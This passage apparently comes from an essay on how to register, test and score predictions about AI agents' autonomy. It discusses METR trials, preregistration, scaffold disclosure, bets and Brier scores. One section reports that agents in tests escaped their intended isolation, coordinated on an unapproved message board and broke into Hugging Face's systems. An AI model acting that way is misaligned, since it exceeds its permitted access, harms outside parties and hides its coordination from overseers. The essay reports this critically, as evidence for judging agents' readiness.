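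Anthropic's data on its own staff are more useful for this dispute because they show both how often people intervened and how often Claude succeeded. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people had only become more trusting, interventions would have fallen but the success rate would not have risen. But the staff chose the tasks, so they may have learned which ones Claude could do.

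For other companies' products, Anthropic could see only individual actions. It found signs of human involvement in 73% of them and judged 0.8% irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, so the study can show little about agents in fields such as medicine or finance. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons. A person may also review the results of an agent that appears to work alone, at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see.

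### A trial that became hard to repeat

A study of usage can't show what would have happened without the agent. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to find out. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had made them faster.

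That slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so the finding is now out of date. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
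| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

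Keeping tasks out of a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces eight of them to nine and a half hours each and the other two to one hour each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

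Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could hardly say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but treats the data as very weak evidence of how much larger. Bowley objected to posts presenting the 18% as a new finding of higher productivity. The criticism is justified, because the figure covers only ten people and its interval includes no effect. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, started from an overall speedup of about 6% and reached 20% with assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large effect.

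Other methods avoid the refusals but have their own biases. METR (2026) estimated from logs that seven of its technical staff cut the time their tasks took by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 when they used Claude Code in January. The researcher who did the analysis considers this a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people use agents for the tasks that suit them. They may also do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, an agent may save days of work on an interactive dashboard that nobody would have built by hand, but that may have little value. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers to try to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. This is a better question, but the survey still relies on self-reports.

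By late 2025, some skilled people were turning down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without their agents. This shows that they trusted and liked the tools, but developers in the first trial had also believed that AI was helping them while it slowed them down. Even a precise measure of speedup wouldn't show how autonomous the agents were, because a tool that needs constant direction can save a lot of time, and an agent that works alone can save none if somebody has to redo the result.

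### When agents entered real systems during tests

In 2026, agents from several developers entered real outside systems during tests. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 700 agents from one another. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the intrusion over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

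This is evidence that agents can sustain a joint project for days without a person organizing it, but it does not show that they can do open-ended work in general. An intruder gets clear feedback, since an attempt to enter a system either works or fails, and hundreds of agents can try many approaches until one succeeds. The shadow evaluations instead tested whether an agent can tell which ideas are worth pursuing without such feedback.

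The agents showed poor judgment in these incidents. A sensible employee who found an unexpected way out of a test would stop and ask. Anthropic, which disclosed four similar cases, concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Worriers can cite this as evidence of a dangerous propensity, and skeptics can rightly add that an agent with such poor judgment isn't ready to work unsupervised. In the terms used earlier, these agents had more autonomy in use than anyone had permitted.

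The incidents also exposed faults in the tests. If a tester treats 700 runs as independent while the agents are sharing what they learn, the success rate doesn't show what one agent can do alone. If a model believes it is in a simulation, its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if it knew it was acting in the real world. A list of incidents also doesn't give a rate. To compare developers or models, someone would have to count every run in which an agent had a chance to get out, including those in which it stayed inside.

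### Who could check the figures

Nearly all these figures come from the companies they describe. When Anthropic published its 26%, it promised to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. They would monitor such figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. In October 2026, the company announced that six METR employees had this kind of access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

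In its assessment that autumn, METR used such access to conduct around 15 interviews and examine internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but have to trust METR about what they contain. That is much better than trusting the company alone, but it won't satisfy a skeptic who thinks METR interprets ambiguous data too dramatically.

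Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed reports to government officials and more general ones to the public. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could use its legal powers to require disclosure. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more careful, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. Mowshowitz favors having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help when a company conceals something even from its evaluators.

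An embedded evaluator could run some checks that reveal hardly any secrets. The evaluator could draw a random sample of the tasks behind the 26%, have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish only how often their ratings matched Claude's. The evaluator could also record who chose each sampled task, how long the person spent on the instruction, and how much of the result somebody checked. These records would show how much human direction remains in work that Claude "leads".

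## Writing the prediction down before the result is known

Even with good records of how much people direct AI systems, the two sides can argue about what the records mean. Preregistration limits that argument by having the people involved fix the prediction, the method and how they will interpret each possible result before the test is run. Psychologists adopted it after a large 2015 project repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large.

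Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, attributes much of this to choices researchers make after seeing some of their data, such as whom to exclude, when to stop and which outcome to report. Each choice may be defensible, but a researcher with many choices can find a combination that produces the result she hoped for. Experiments with AI agents involve even more choices, and trying another one can take seconds and cost pennies.

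To show how design choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant first number influence an estimate. She varied the model, the instructions, the question and three other choices, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these findings with a method that looked reasonable.

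The same can happen in a test of autonomy. Suppose an agent writes an acceptable paper 30% of the time and passes a test if graders accept at least five of its ten papers. It will pass by luck about 15% of the time. A team that tries five equally good scaffolds on separate sets of papers and reports only the best result has a 56% chance of announcing a pass.

Some economists doubt that preregistration makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions in secret, and that published code shows only the version the researchers kept. A stronger objection is that researchers can try many versions first and register afterwards. Her template therefore asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A dishonest researcher can still lie about this, but when two sides disagree, the opponent can help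 choose the tasks, which makes it much harder to rehearse in secret.

### The procedure, in order

Vaccaro wrote her template for experiments on how AI agents behave, but most of it also suits tests of what they can do. The template commits the researcher to a method. Skeptics and worriers also have to commit to how they will interpret the result, so the steps below add that requirement.

1. State the disputed claim with a date, and record each side's probability. "By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, so name the day.

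2. Choose an event that people can observe much sooner. Give it two dates, one by which the agent must finish and one by which the judges must rule.

3. Name the exact model version and the date of access, because a company can change how a model behaves without changing its name. If the model doesn't exist yet, write a rule for choosing it.

4. Fix the scaffold and the full wording of the instructions. A summary isn't enough, since small changes in wording can alter what a model does.

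5. Set the budget in money, computing power, time and number of attempts. An agent with more to spend may choose a different strategy, so the budget affects more than its speed.

6. List the help that people may give, and decide what happens if they give more.

7. Name the judges and their substitutes, the grading form and a rule for disagreements. If an AI model does any of the grading, fix its version and instructions too.

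8. Decide what happens if the test becomes impossible or too easy. A developer may withdraw the model, or the answers may leak. Vaccaro accepts changes midway if the rule for them comes first. For example, researchers may register that they will switch to a harder backup set if agents score above 90% in a pilot.

9. Record what each side will believe after a success and after a failure, and check that the numbers are coherent. List the objections that each side might raise.

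10. Disclose all pilot runs, confirm in writing that the real test has not begun, and deposit the document in a public registry such as OSF Registries. Anyone who later departs from the plan should say so and give a reason.

The testers can still explore after registering a prediction. If they notice something unexpected in the logs, they can report it as exploratory and register a new test to confirm it.

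### Why the scaffold belongs in the registration

People often name the model in a prediction but forget the scaffold, which can matter more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite scores on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks. In one standard scaffold, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in another, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

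Because those scaffolds came from different teams and differed in many ways, Zhang and colleagues ran their own comparison on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in three scaffolds and ran each combination twice. The bare scaffold could not retry failed steps or check the work. The improved one condensed the context and retried after errors. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

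| Model | Bare scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model came first in one scaffold. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5. This doesn't prove that scaffolds matter more in general, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar ability and made one scaffold very basic. With only 100 tasks, the small gaps between models may also be due to chance. But two people who bet on "GLM-5.1" without naming a scaffold would have left open a choice that changed its score by 13 points.

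Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score. It covers seven layers:

- execution, including the limits on steps and time
- the tools the agent has
- the context it sees and remembers
- scheduling, such as when it retries or stops
- the records it leaves
- the checks on its work
- governance, which includes the actions that need human approval

For example, the card for a six-day research task would show whether the agent can still access on day five what it ruled out on day one.

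To compare models, Zhang and colleagues recommend using one scaffold for all of them or testing every model in every scaffold. A dispute about what agents can do needs a different rule, because a standard scaffold may suit the chosen model badly. The worriers should choose the scaffold and freeze it before the test. If they want to try two, they should register both, along with how the results will be combined. If a pass in either scaffold counted, and the agent faced different papers in each, the 30% agent's chance of a lucky pass would rise from 15% to about 28%.

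### A specimen registration

The registration below and both people's probabilities are invented. The registration uses shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disputed claim | Before January 1, 2030, a company's AI systems do AI research for six months in a row while no person chooses questions, designs experiments or interprets results |
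| Event | The original authors would accept the agent's paper in at least five of ten shadow evaluations |
| Dates | The agent finishes by October 31, 2027; the graders rule by December 31, 2027 |
| Model | The public model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on August 1, 2027, leaving out any whose developer restricts its use for AI research |
| Scaffold | The worrier's choice, tuned on three practice papers and published with its card by August 31 |
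| Budget | Six days, $5,000 of model use and $5,000 of GPU time per paper; one attempt at each |
| Human help | People may restart crashed software, solve CAPTCHAs and pay bills, but may not comment on the research; a paper that gets other help counts as a rejection |
| Papers | Each side picks five from a pool of volunteers' papers and may veto two of the other's choices |
| Judges | Two authors of each original paper; "accept" means at least 4 out of 6 overall, and a third author settles disagreements |
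| If a test fails | Three reserve papers replace any that leak or lose their graders; with fewer than ten valid tests, the result is void |
| If it looks too easy | If the agent passes all three practice papers, the event stands and the two sides also register a harder one |

They then record their beliefs:

| | Worrier | Skeptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 60% | 10% | |
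| Disputed claim, now | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| Disputed claim, after a success | 70% | 23% | 47 |
| Disputed claim, after a failure | 20% | 3% | 17 |

Both sets are coherent, since the weighted averages return the present beliefs:

worrier: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 42% + 8% = 50%

skeptic: 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 2.3% + 2.7% = 5%

If the skeptic had written 60% for his belief after a success, the first term alone would have been 6%, which is more than his present forecast of 5%. He would have had to raise that forecast, lower the 60%, or lower his stated probability of a success.

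A success would raise the skeptic's probability by 18 points, more than quadrupling it, and the worrier's by 20, so the gap between them would grow from 45 points to 47. A failure would shrink the gap to 17 points, almost entirely because the worrier's probability would drop by 30. The compromise probability of success, calculated as it was earlier for the METR question, is 29% here, which makes the expected gap about 26 points. The two should therefore expect to converge, but only because the test may fail.

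However, percentage points hide some of the agreement. The worrier's odds on the claim are now 19 times the skeptic's, and after either result they would be about eight times the skeptic's. A success would therefore shrink the ratio between their odds, even though it would widen the gap in percentage points.

So when choosing an event, the two sides should look at each outcome separately, because an event that does well on average can still have an outcome that resolves little of their disagreement. Here they should ask why the skeptic would stop at 23%. Perhaps he thinks that spending six days on a question somebody else chose is much easier than spending six months choosing questions. They could then register a second event, in which an agent has to run its own research program for a month, and test it only if the first succeeds.

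They could also look for an event that the claim almost certainly requires. If both considered the event strictly necessary, a failure would lower both their estimates to zero. A success would raise the worrier's estimate to 50 ÷ 60, or 83%, and the skeptic's to 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, leaving a gap of 33 points. The event in the specimen is not strictly necessary, because a company might automate its research by turning it into problems that can be scored, without its agents ever writing a paper that these authors would accept. This is partly why the worrier would still be at 20% after a failure.

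### Thresholds that nobody can measure

A prediction with a number and a date can still be impossible to judge if no available test can reliably measure the result. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Nearly all of that range was above 16 hours, the most that METR's suite could then measure reliably. By early March, she expected more than 100 hours, "if we could measure this". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes a forecast that time horizons will reach "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

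These forecasts may well be right, but METR's suite could not have settled them. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A worrier can then say the agent is beyond the suite's range, and a skeptic can say nobody has measured a 100-hour horizon.

To avoid this, the two sides should check, before registering a prediction, that the test could give either answer. They should set the threshold well inside the measurable range and name the version of the suite, since METR added much longer tasks in November and the same model may get a different figure on them. If no suite's range extends far enough, they can register a number of successes instead, such as six on twelve named tasks that took people 80 to 200 hours each.

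The prediction should also specify whether it counts one person's working time or a team's calendar time. Cotra points out that several people can often share a month-long software project, but not an hour of debugging. A task might take one person 160 hours but a team of eight only a week. METR measures the time one person needs, but a colleague of Cotra's has suggested that the team's calendar time is a better guide to difficulty. The two figures hardly differ for short tasks, but for month-long ones the choice between them could determine whether a prediction is true.

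### Words that both sides read differently

"Autonomously" is the word most likely to cause trouble in this dispute. Suppose an agent writes a good paper after a person has picked the question, chosen the best of 20 drafts and pointed out a gap in one argument. Some people would call this autonomous, and others would say that one or more of the three kinds of help rules that out.

Cotra had this problem when she scored ten of her own predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper "from scratch" that was fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. But several people told her that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She called the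 prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

Two of her other predictions were unclear because they lacked a budget, a scaffold or a limit on help. She suspected that an agent could organize a child's birthday party, but perhaps only with more setup and expense than anyone would want. People were also selling simple games advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but she doubted that their makers had given the AI only the single paragraph of instructions that her prediction allowed.

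Some forecasters leave the key term undefined. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade "AGI 2027", the full text of the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and scored the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't help when a prediction states no conditions. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 had the same problem. *2025 in AI predictions* rated it "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

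The two sides can fix this by replacing the word with a list of what people may do, then testing the list by separately judging five or six imaginary cases, such as the paper with 20 drafts. If their judgments differ, they rewrite the list. This would have helped with the METR question from the adversarial collaboration, because an agent might "avoid being shut down" by renting accounts with several cloud companies and copying itself among them, or by breaking into private computing clusters, which is much harder.

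### A registration that nobody froze

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows what can go wrong between writing a plan and finalizing it. Park and Choi had an agent repeatedly edit a website to win more signups from simulated users. In one condition, the experiment accepted every change the agent called an improvement. In another, an evaluator accepted a change only if signups had risen. They predicted that the first condition would accept a much larger share of useless changes.

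Park and Choi recorded their hypotheses and thresholds before the experiment. They also planned to freeze the document with a commit hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, but had not done so before the pilot. In the draft, they defined a useless change as one that left signups exactly the same. But every unhelpful change that the agent got accepted had reduced signups, so under this definition the share of useless changes was 0% in both conditions, and the result could neither support nor refute the hypothesis. Park and Choi then widened the definition to include changes that reduced signups. The share in the first condition became 56%, and they accepted the hypothesis.

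The new definition is clearly better, since a change that drives users away is worse than one that does nothing. Park and Choi were also right to report both versions afterwards and call the pilot exploratory. But readers cannot know whether Park and Choi would have corrected a mistake that had worked in their favor.

The simplest safeguard is to prevent the test from running until the document is frozen. Each side keeps a copy, they publish its hash, and the program that runs the agent won't start without the hash. Before freezing the scoring rules, they should also try them on made-up results, including absurd and disastrous ones. One made-up row in which signups fell would have exposed the error in Park and Choi's definition.

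### Excuses invented afterwards

People can reinterpret a prediction even when the result is clear. In *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a reviewer grades forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. One forecast remains true if it means only that the very best AI stays proprietary. The reviewer graded a broader reading, because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it, and invited readers to disagree. Both readings are reasonable, so the grade depends on a choice the reviewer made two years after the forecast.

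Excuses about AI tests are fairly predictable, so people can list them in advance and agree on what would make each one valid. For the specimen, the list might look like this:

| Objection | Who might raise it | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold held the agent back | Worrier | If the same model, in another scaffold, gets at least five of ten new papers accepted within three months |
| The authors disliked any approach but their own | Worrier | If outside reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote the papers would accept at least five |
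| A newer model would have passed | Worrier | Never for this event, but she may register a new prediction |
| The questions were too easy | Skeptic | Never, because he picked half the papers and could veto others |
| The agent found the original paper | Skeptic | If the logs show it; a reserve paper then replaces that one |
| People steered the research | Skeptic | For each paper whose log shows help that isn't on the list |

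If one of the worrier's first two objections counts, both people go back to their original probabilities. Some objections cost her money, since she has to pay for ten more papers before she can blame the scaffold.

Somebody will eventually think of a good objection that isn't on the list. It shouldn't change the ruling, because then the result would depend on who was best at inventing objections, but it shouldn't be ignored either. The person who raises it should say what else would follow if it were true and register that as the next prediction.

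### Public bets and forecasting questions

A bet gives both sides a reason to be careful about the terms, and losing one is embarrassing. The best-known bet on this subject is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is skeptical of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 30, 2024) lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

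The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for new novels.
3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert.
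7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement.
9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement.
10. Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Some of the terms would suit any registered prediction. A panel that both men accept will judge the outcome, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. A task counts if it is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it yet. The bettors also ruled out using ten completely separate systems. Other terms remain loose. For example, a later amendment to the mathematics task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers but still has "TBA" in place of a page limit.

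The bet has two weaknesses as a test of autonomy. Only the three prize-level tasks limit human involvement, and Brundage has to win at least one of them because he can miss only two tasks overall. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a comment archived under *Miles Brundage*, worried that AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery but fall short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus could then claim victory. A win for Marcus might show very little, even though a win for Brundage would be strong evidence of very capable AI.

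The odds are also weaker evidence of what each man believed than they seem. Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 should think he has at least a 91% chance of winning. If the ten tasks were independent, Brundage would need to give each of them about an 89% chance. Marcus only had to think Brundage's chance of winning was below 91%, which many worriers would also have thought. A note in the bet warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the outcome only decides who picks the charity. An early forecast from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

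The bet is still open. Marcus, one of the bettors, counted at most four tasks that any system had solved, and perhaps none, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* at the end of 2025. His count is now a year old. Since then, Claude Fable has finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, so the panel may have more to consider on the video game task, although the bet requires new games and quick learning.

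Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has already conceded a similar bet. In March 2025, he gave the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu 3-to-1 odds that AI would not produce top-level mathematics papers on its own by 2030. Besiroglu staked $250, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Litt was to judge the papers himself, which worked because Besiroglu trusted him. By February 2026, Litt expected to lose, according to his statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and he conceded in August. AI had not yet met the terms of the bet, but OpenAI had just announced ten new mathematical results, and Litt expected AI to do so very soon.

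Besiroglu and Litt worked out the terms in a thread on X, but later accounts of those terms differ. Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, sets a standard of number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a budget of $100,000 of computing per paper, and a date of March 2030. In February, Litt described the standard as the best few papers of 2025 and the budget as roughly what human experts would cost. These differences could have affected the outcome in a close case.

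Litt's explanation also shows that a bet leaves out the assumptions behind it. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models turned out to do excellent work in only a small part of what mathematicians do, so the event he had bet on no longer meant what he had expected. If he had written down in 2025 what he would believe about AI mathematicians after losing, he and Besiroglu might have noticed the assumption and chosen a broader event.

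*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the clearest terms. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession won't count by itself. Official statistics should make the bet easy to judge, but the result may take seven years, and MacAskill's side could lose even if agents do months of research alone, if the economy adapts slowly.

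Forecasting sites add a crowd, a probability that people can update, and often a judge with no stake in the answer. They also handle long lists better than bets do, because asking a separate question about each item shows where people disagree. In an earlier bet, described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett would lose if just two items on a list came true by the end of 2025. Brundage needs eight out of ten, so the same amount of AI progress could be enough for Besiroglu and Barnett to lose their bet but not enough for Brundage to win his.

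But a crowd's single probability doesn't show what skeptics and worriers would each conclude from a "yes". A bet doesn't show this either, but it can use a registration as its terms and so combine the advantages of both. In the specimen, any price between 10% and 60% would look favorable to both the skeptic and the worrier. If the worrier put up $35 and the skeptic $65, each would expect to gain $25. Payment would depend only on the ten papers, so they would still have to record separately what the loser agrees to believe about the disputed claim.

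## Judging the results and what each side should now believe

Once the judges have ruled, the two sides need to score each forecast. The usual measure for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the specimen registration, the worrier gave the agent a 60% chance of success and the skeptic gave it 10%.

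| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Worrier, 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Skeptic, 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

Squaring the difference gives people a reason to report what they think. A worrier who thinks the probability is 60% and says so can expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If she said 90% to sound bolder, her expected penalty would rise to 0.33.

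The Brier score is less useful for rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their penalties are 0.980 and 0.998, although the second person thought it ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, used earlier to compare cruxes, separates them much better.

### Why one event can't decide between two worldviews

A single result often favors the worse forecast. If the worrier's 60% is exactly right, the agent will still fail 40% of the time, and the skeptic will then have the better score. Scoring more events reduces this problem, as long as the events are independent.

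| Number of events, each forecast at 60% and 10% | Skeptic scores better although 60% is right | Worrier scores better although 10% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |

Independence is a lot to ask of tests that share a model or a scaffold.

Even a perfect comparison of the two forecasts would not compare the two worldviews, because the worrier's 60% depended on guesses about the graders, the budget and the scaffold as well as on her view of AI research. She could have misjudged the graders and still be right about everything that matters to her. A success shifts the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of six in the worrier's favor, so a reader who had thought the skeptic 20 times as likely to be right should still favor him by more than three to one.

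In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he expects plenty of evidence for one view or the other before strong AGI arrives. But he worried that people won't change their minds, because there may be no single piece of evidence that clearly settles the question. The best remedy available is to keep a running score over many small predictions, each stated so that someone can score it.

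### The joint essay after one year

The November 2025 Asterisk essay is a good test case because people from both sides signed it. It contains several expectations tied to dates or conditions, and a year later some already look doubtful.

| Expectation | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may saturate every capability benchmark in three companies' technical reports | METR's task suite, which included RE-Bench, was nearly saturated by February | Cannot fail, since the writers only called it possible |
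| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI 2027 side now gives a similar milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028 | Open, but no longer shared |
| Before strong AGI, research will speed up, "but not dramatically so" | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace | Depends on "dramatically" |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods | Agents have worked for six days on research, but produced poor papers | Depends on whether the work has to be good |
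| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | They still do | Open |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to independently discover new science | AI has helped solve several famous problems | Depends on "independently" and "science" |

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for any of these, because the essay's only probabilities are the AI 2027 authors' median dates for strong AGI. Whether the expectation about research speed was right depends on how large a speedup the essay's writers meant. Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling as "dramatic", and by that standard they were wrong about at least one company within a year. They may have meant a tenfold speedup, in which case they were right.

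### Three mathematical results and two ambiguous words

Within two weeks in November and December 2026, AI systems contributed to three results that bear on the last prediction in the table. People played a different part in each.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", though he guided the approach at first. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

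The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

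The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

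Whether AI did any of this "independently" depends on which kind of human help rules it out.

| Standard for "independently" | Riemann hypothesis | Spanning trees | Invariant subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplied the main ideas | Only in part, since Alpöge guided the approach | Yes | Yes |
| A computer could check the result without relying on people | Yes | No, the researchers verified it | Yes |
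| AI came up with the question | No | No | No |

"Science" is just as ambiguous. Many people would count mathematics as a science, but it needs no laboratory, and a proof is either valid or not. Someone who meant physics or biology by it can say that none of the three results counts.

If mathematics counts and AI only has to supply the main ideas, the prediction has already failed, more than two years before its 2029 deadline, since AI will presumably not lose the ability by then. If AI has to choose its own question in an experimental science, the prediction has not been refuted. The essay doesn't specify which reading is correct, so either side can now choose the one it prefers.

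Both sides signed the prediction, but its failure would embarrass Narayanan and Kapoor more. The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so they must have thought AI discoveries by then fairly likely. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed because they didn't expect strong AGI any time soon. They can fairly answer that mathematics is the most checkable field, and that they had already written about a gap between checkable and open-ended work, most recently ten days before the Riemann proof. But their 2025 essay made no exception for mathematics. Skeptics who use the gap to explain the proofs should therefore concede that AI can now make major discoveries in mathematics, and restate their prediction for fields without automatic checking.

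Worriers should be careful too. All three problems were famous, so nobody had to judge whether they were worth solving, and it was clear what would count as a solution. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at these judgments. We also can't calculate a success rate from three successes unless the companies list the problems that the same models failed to solve.

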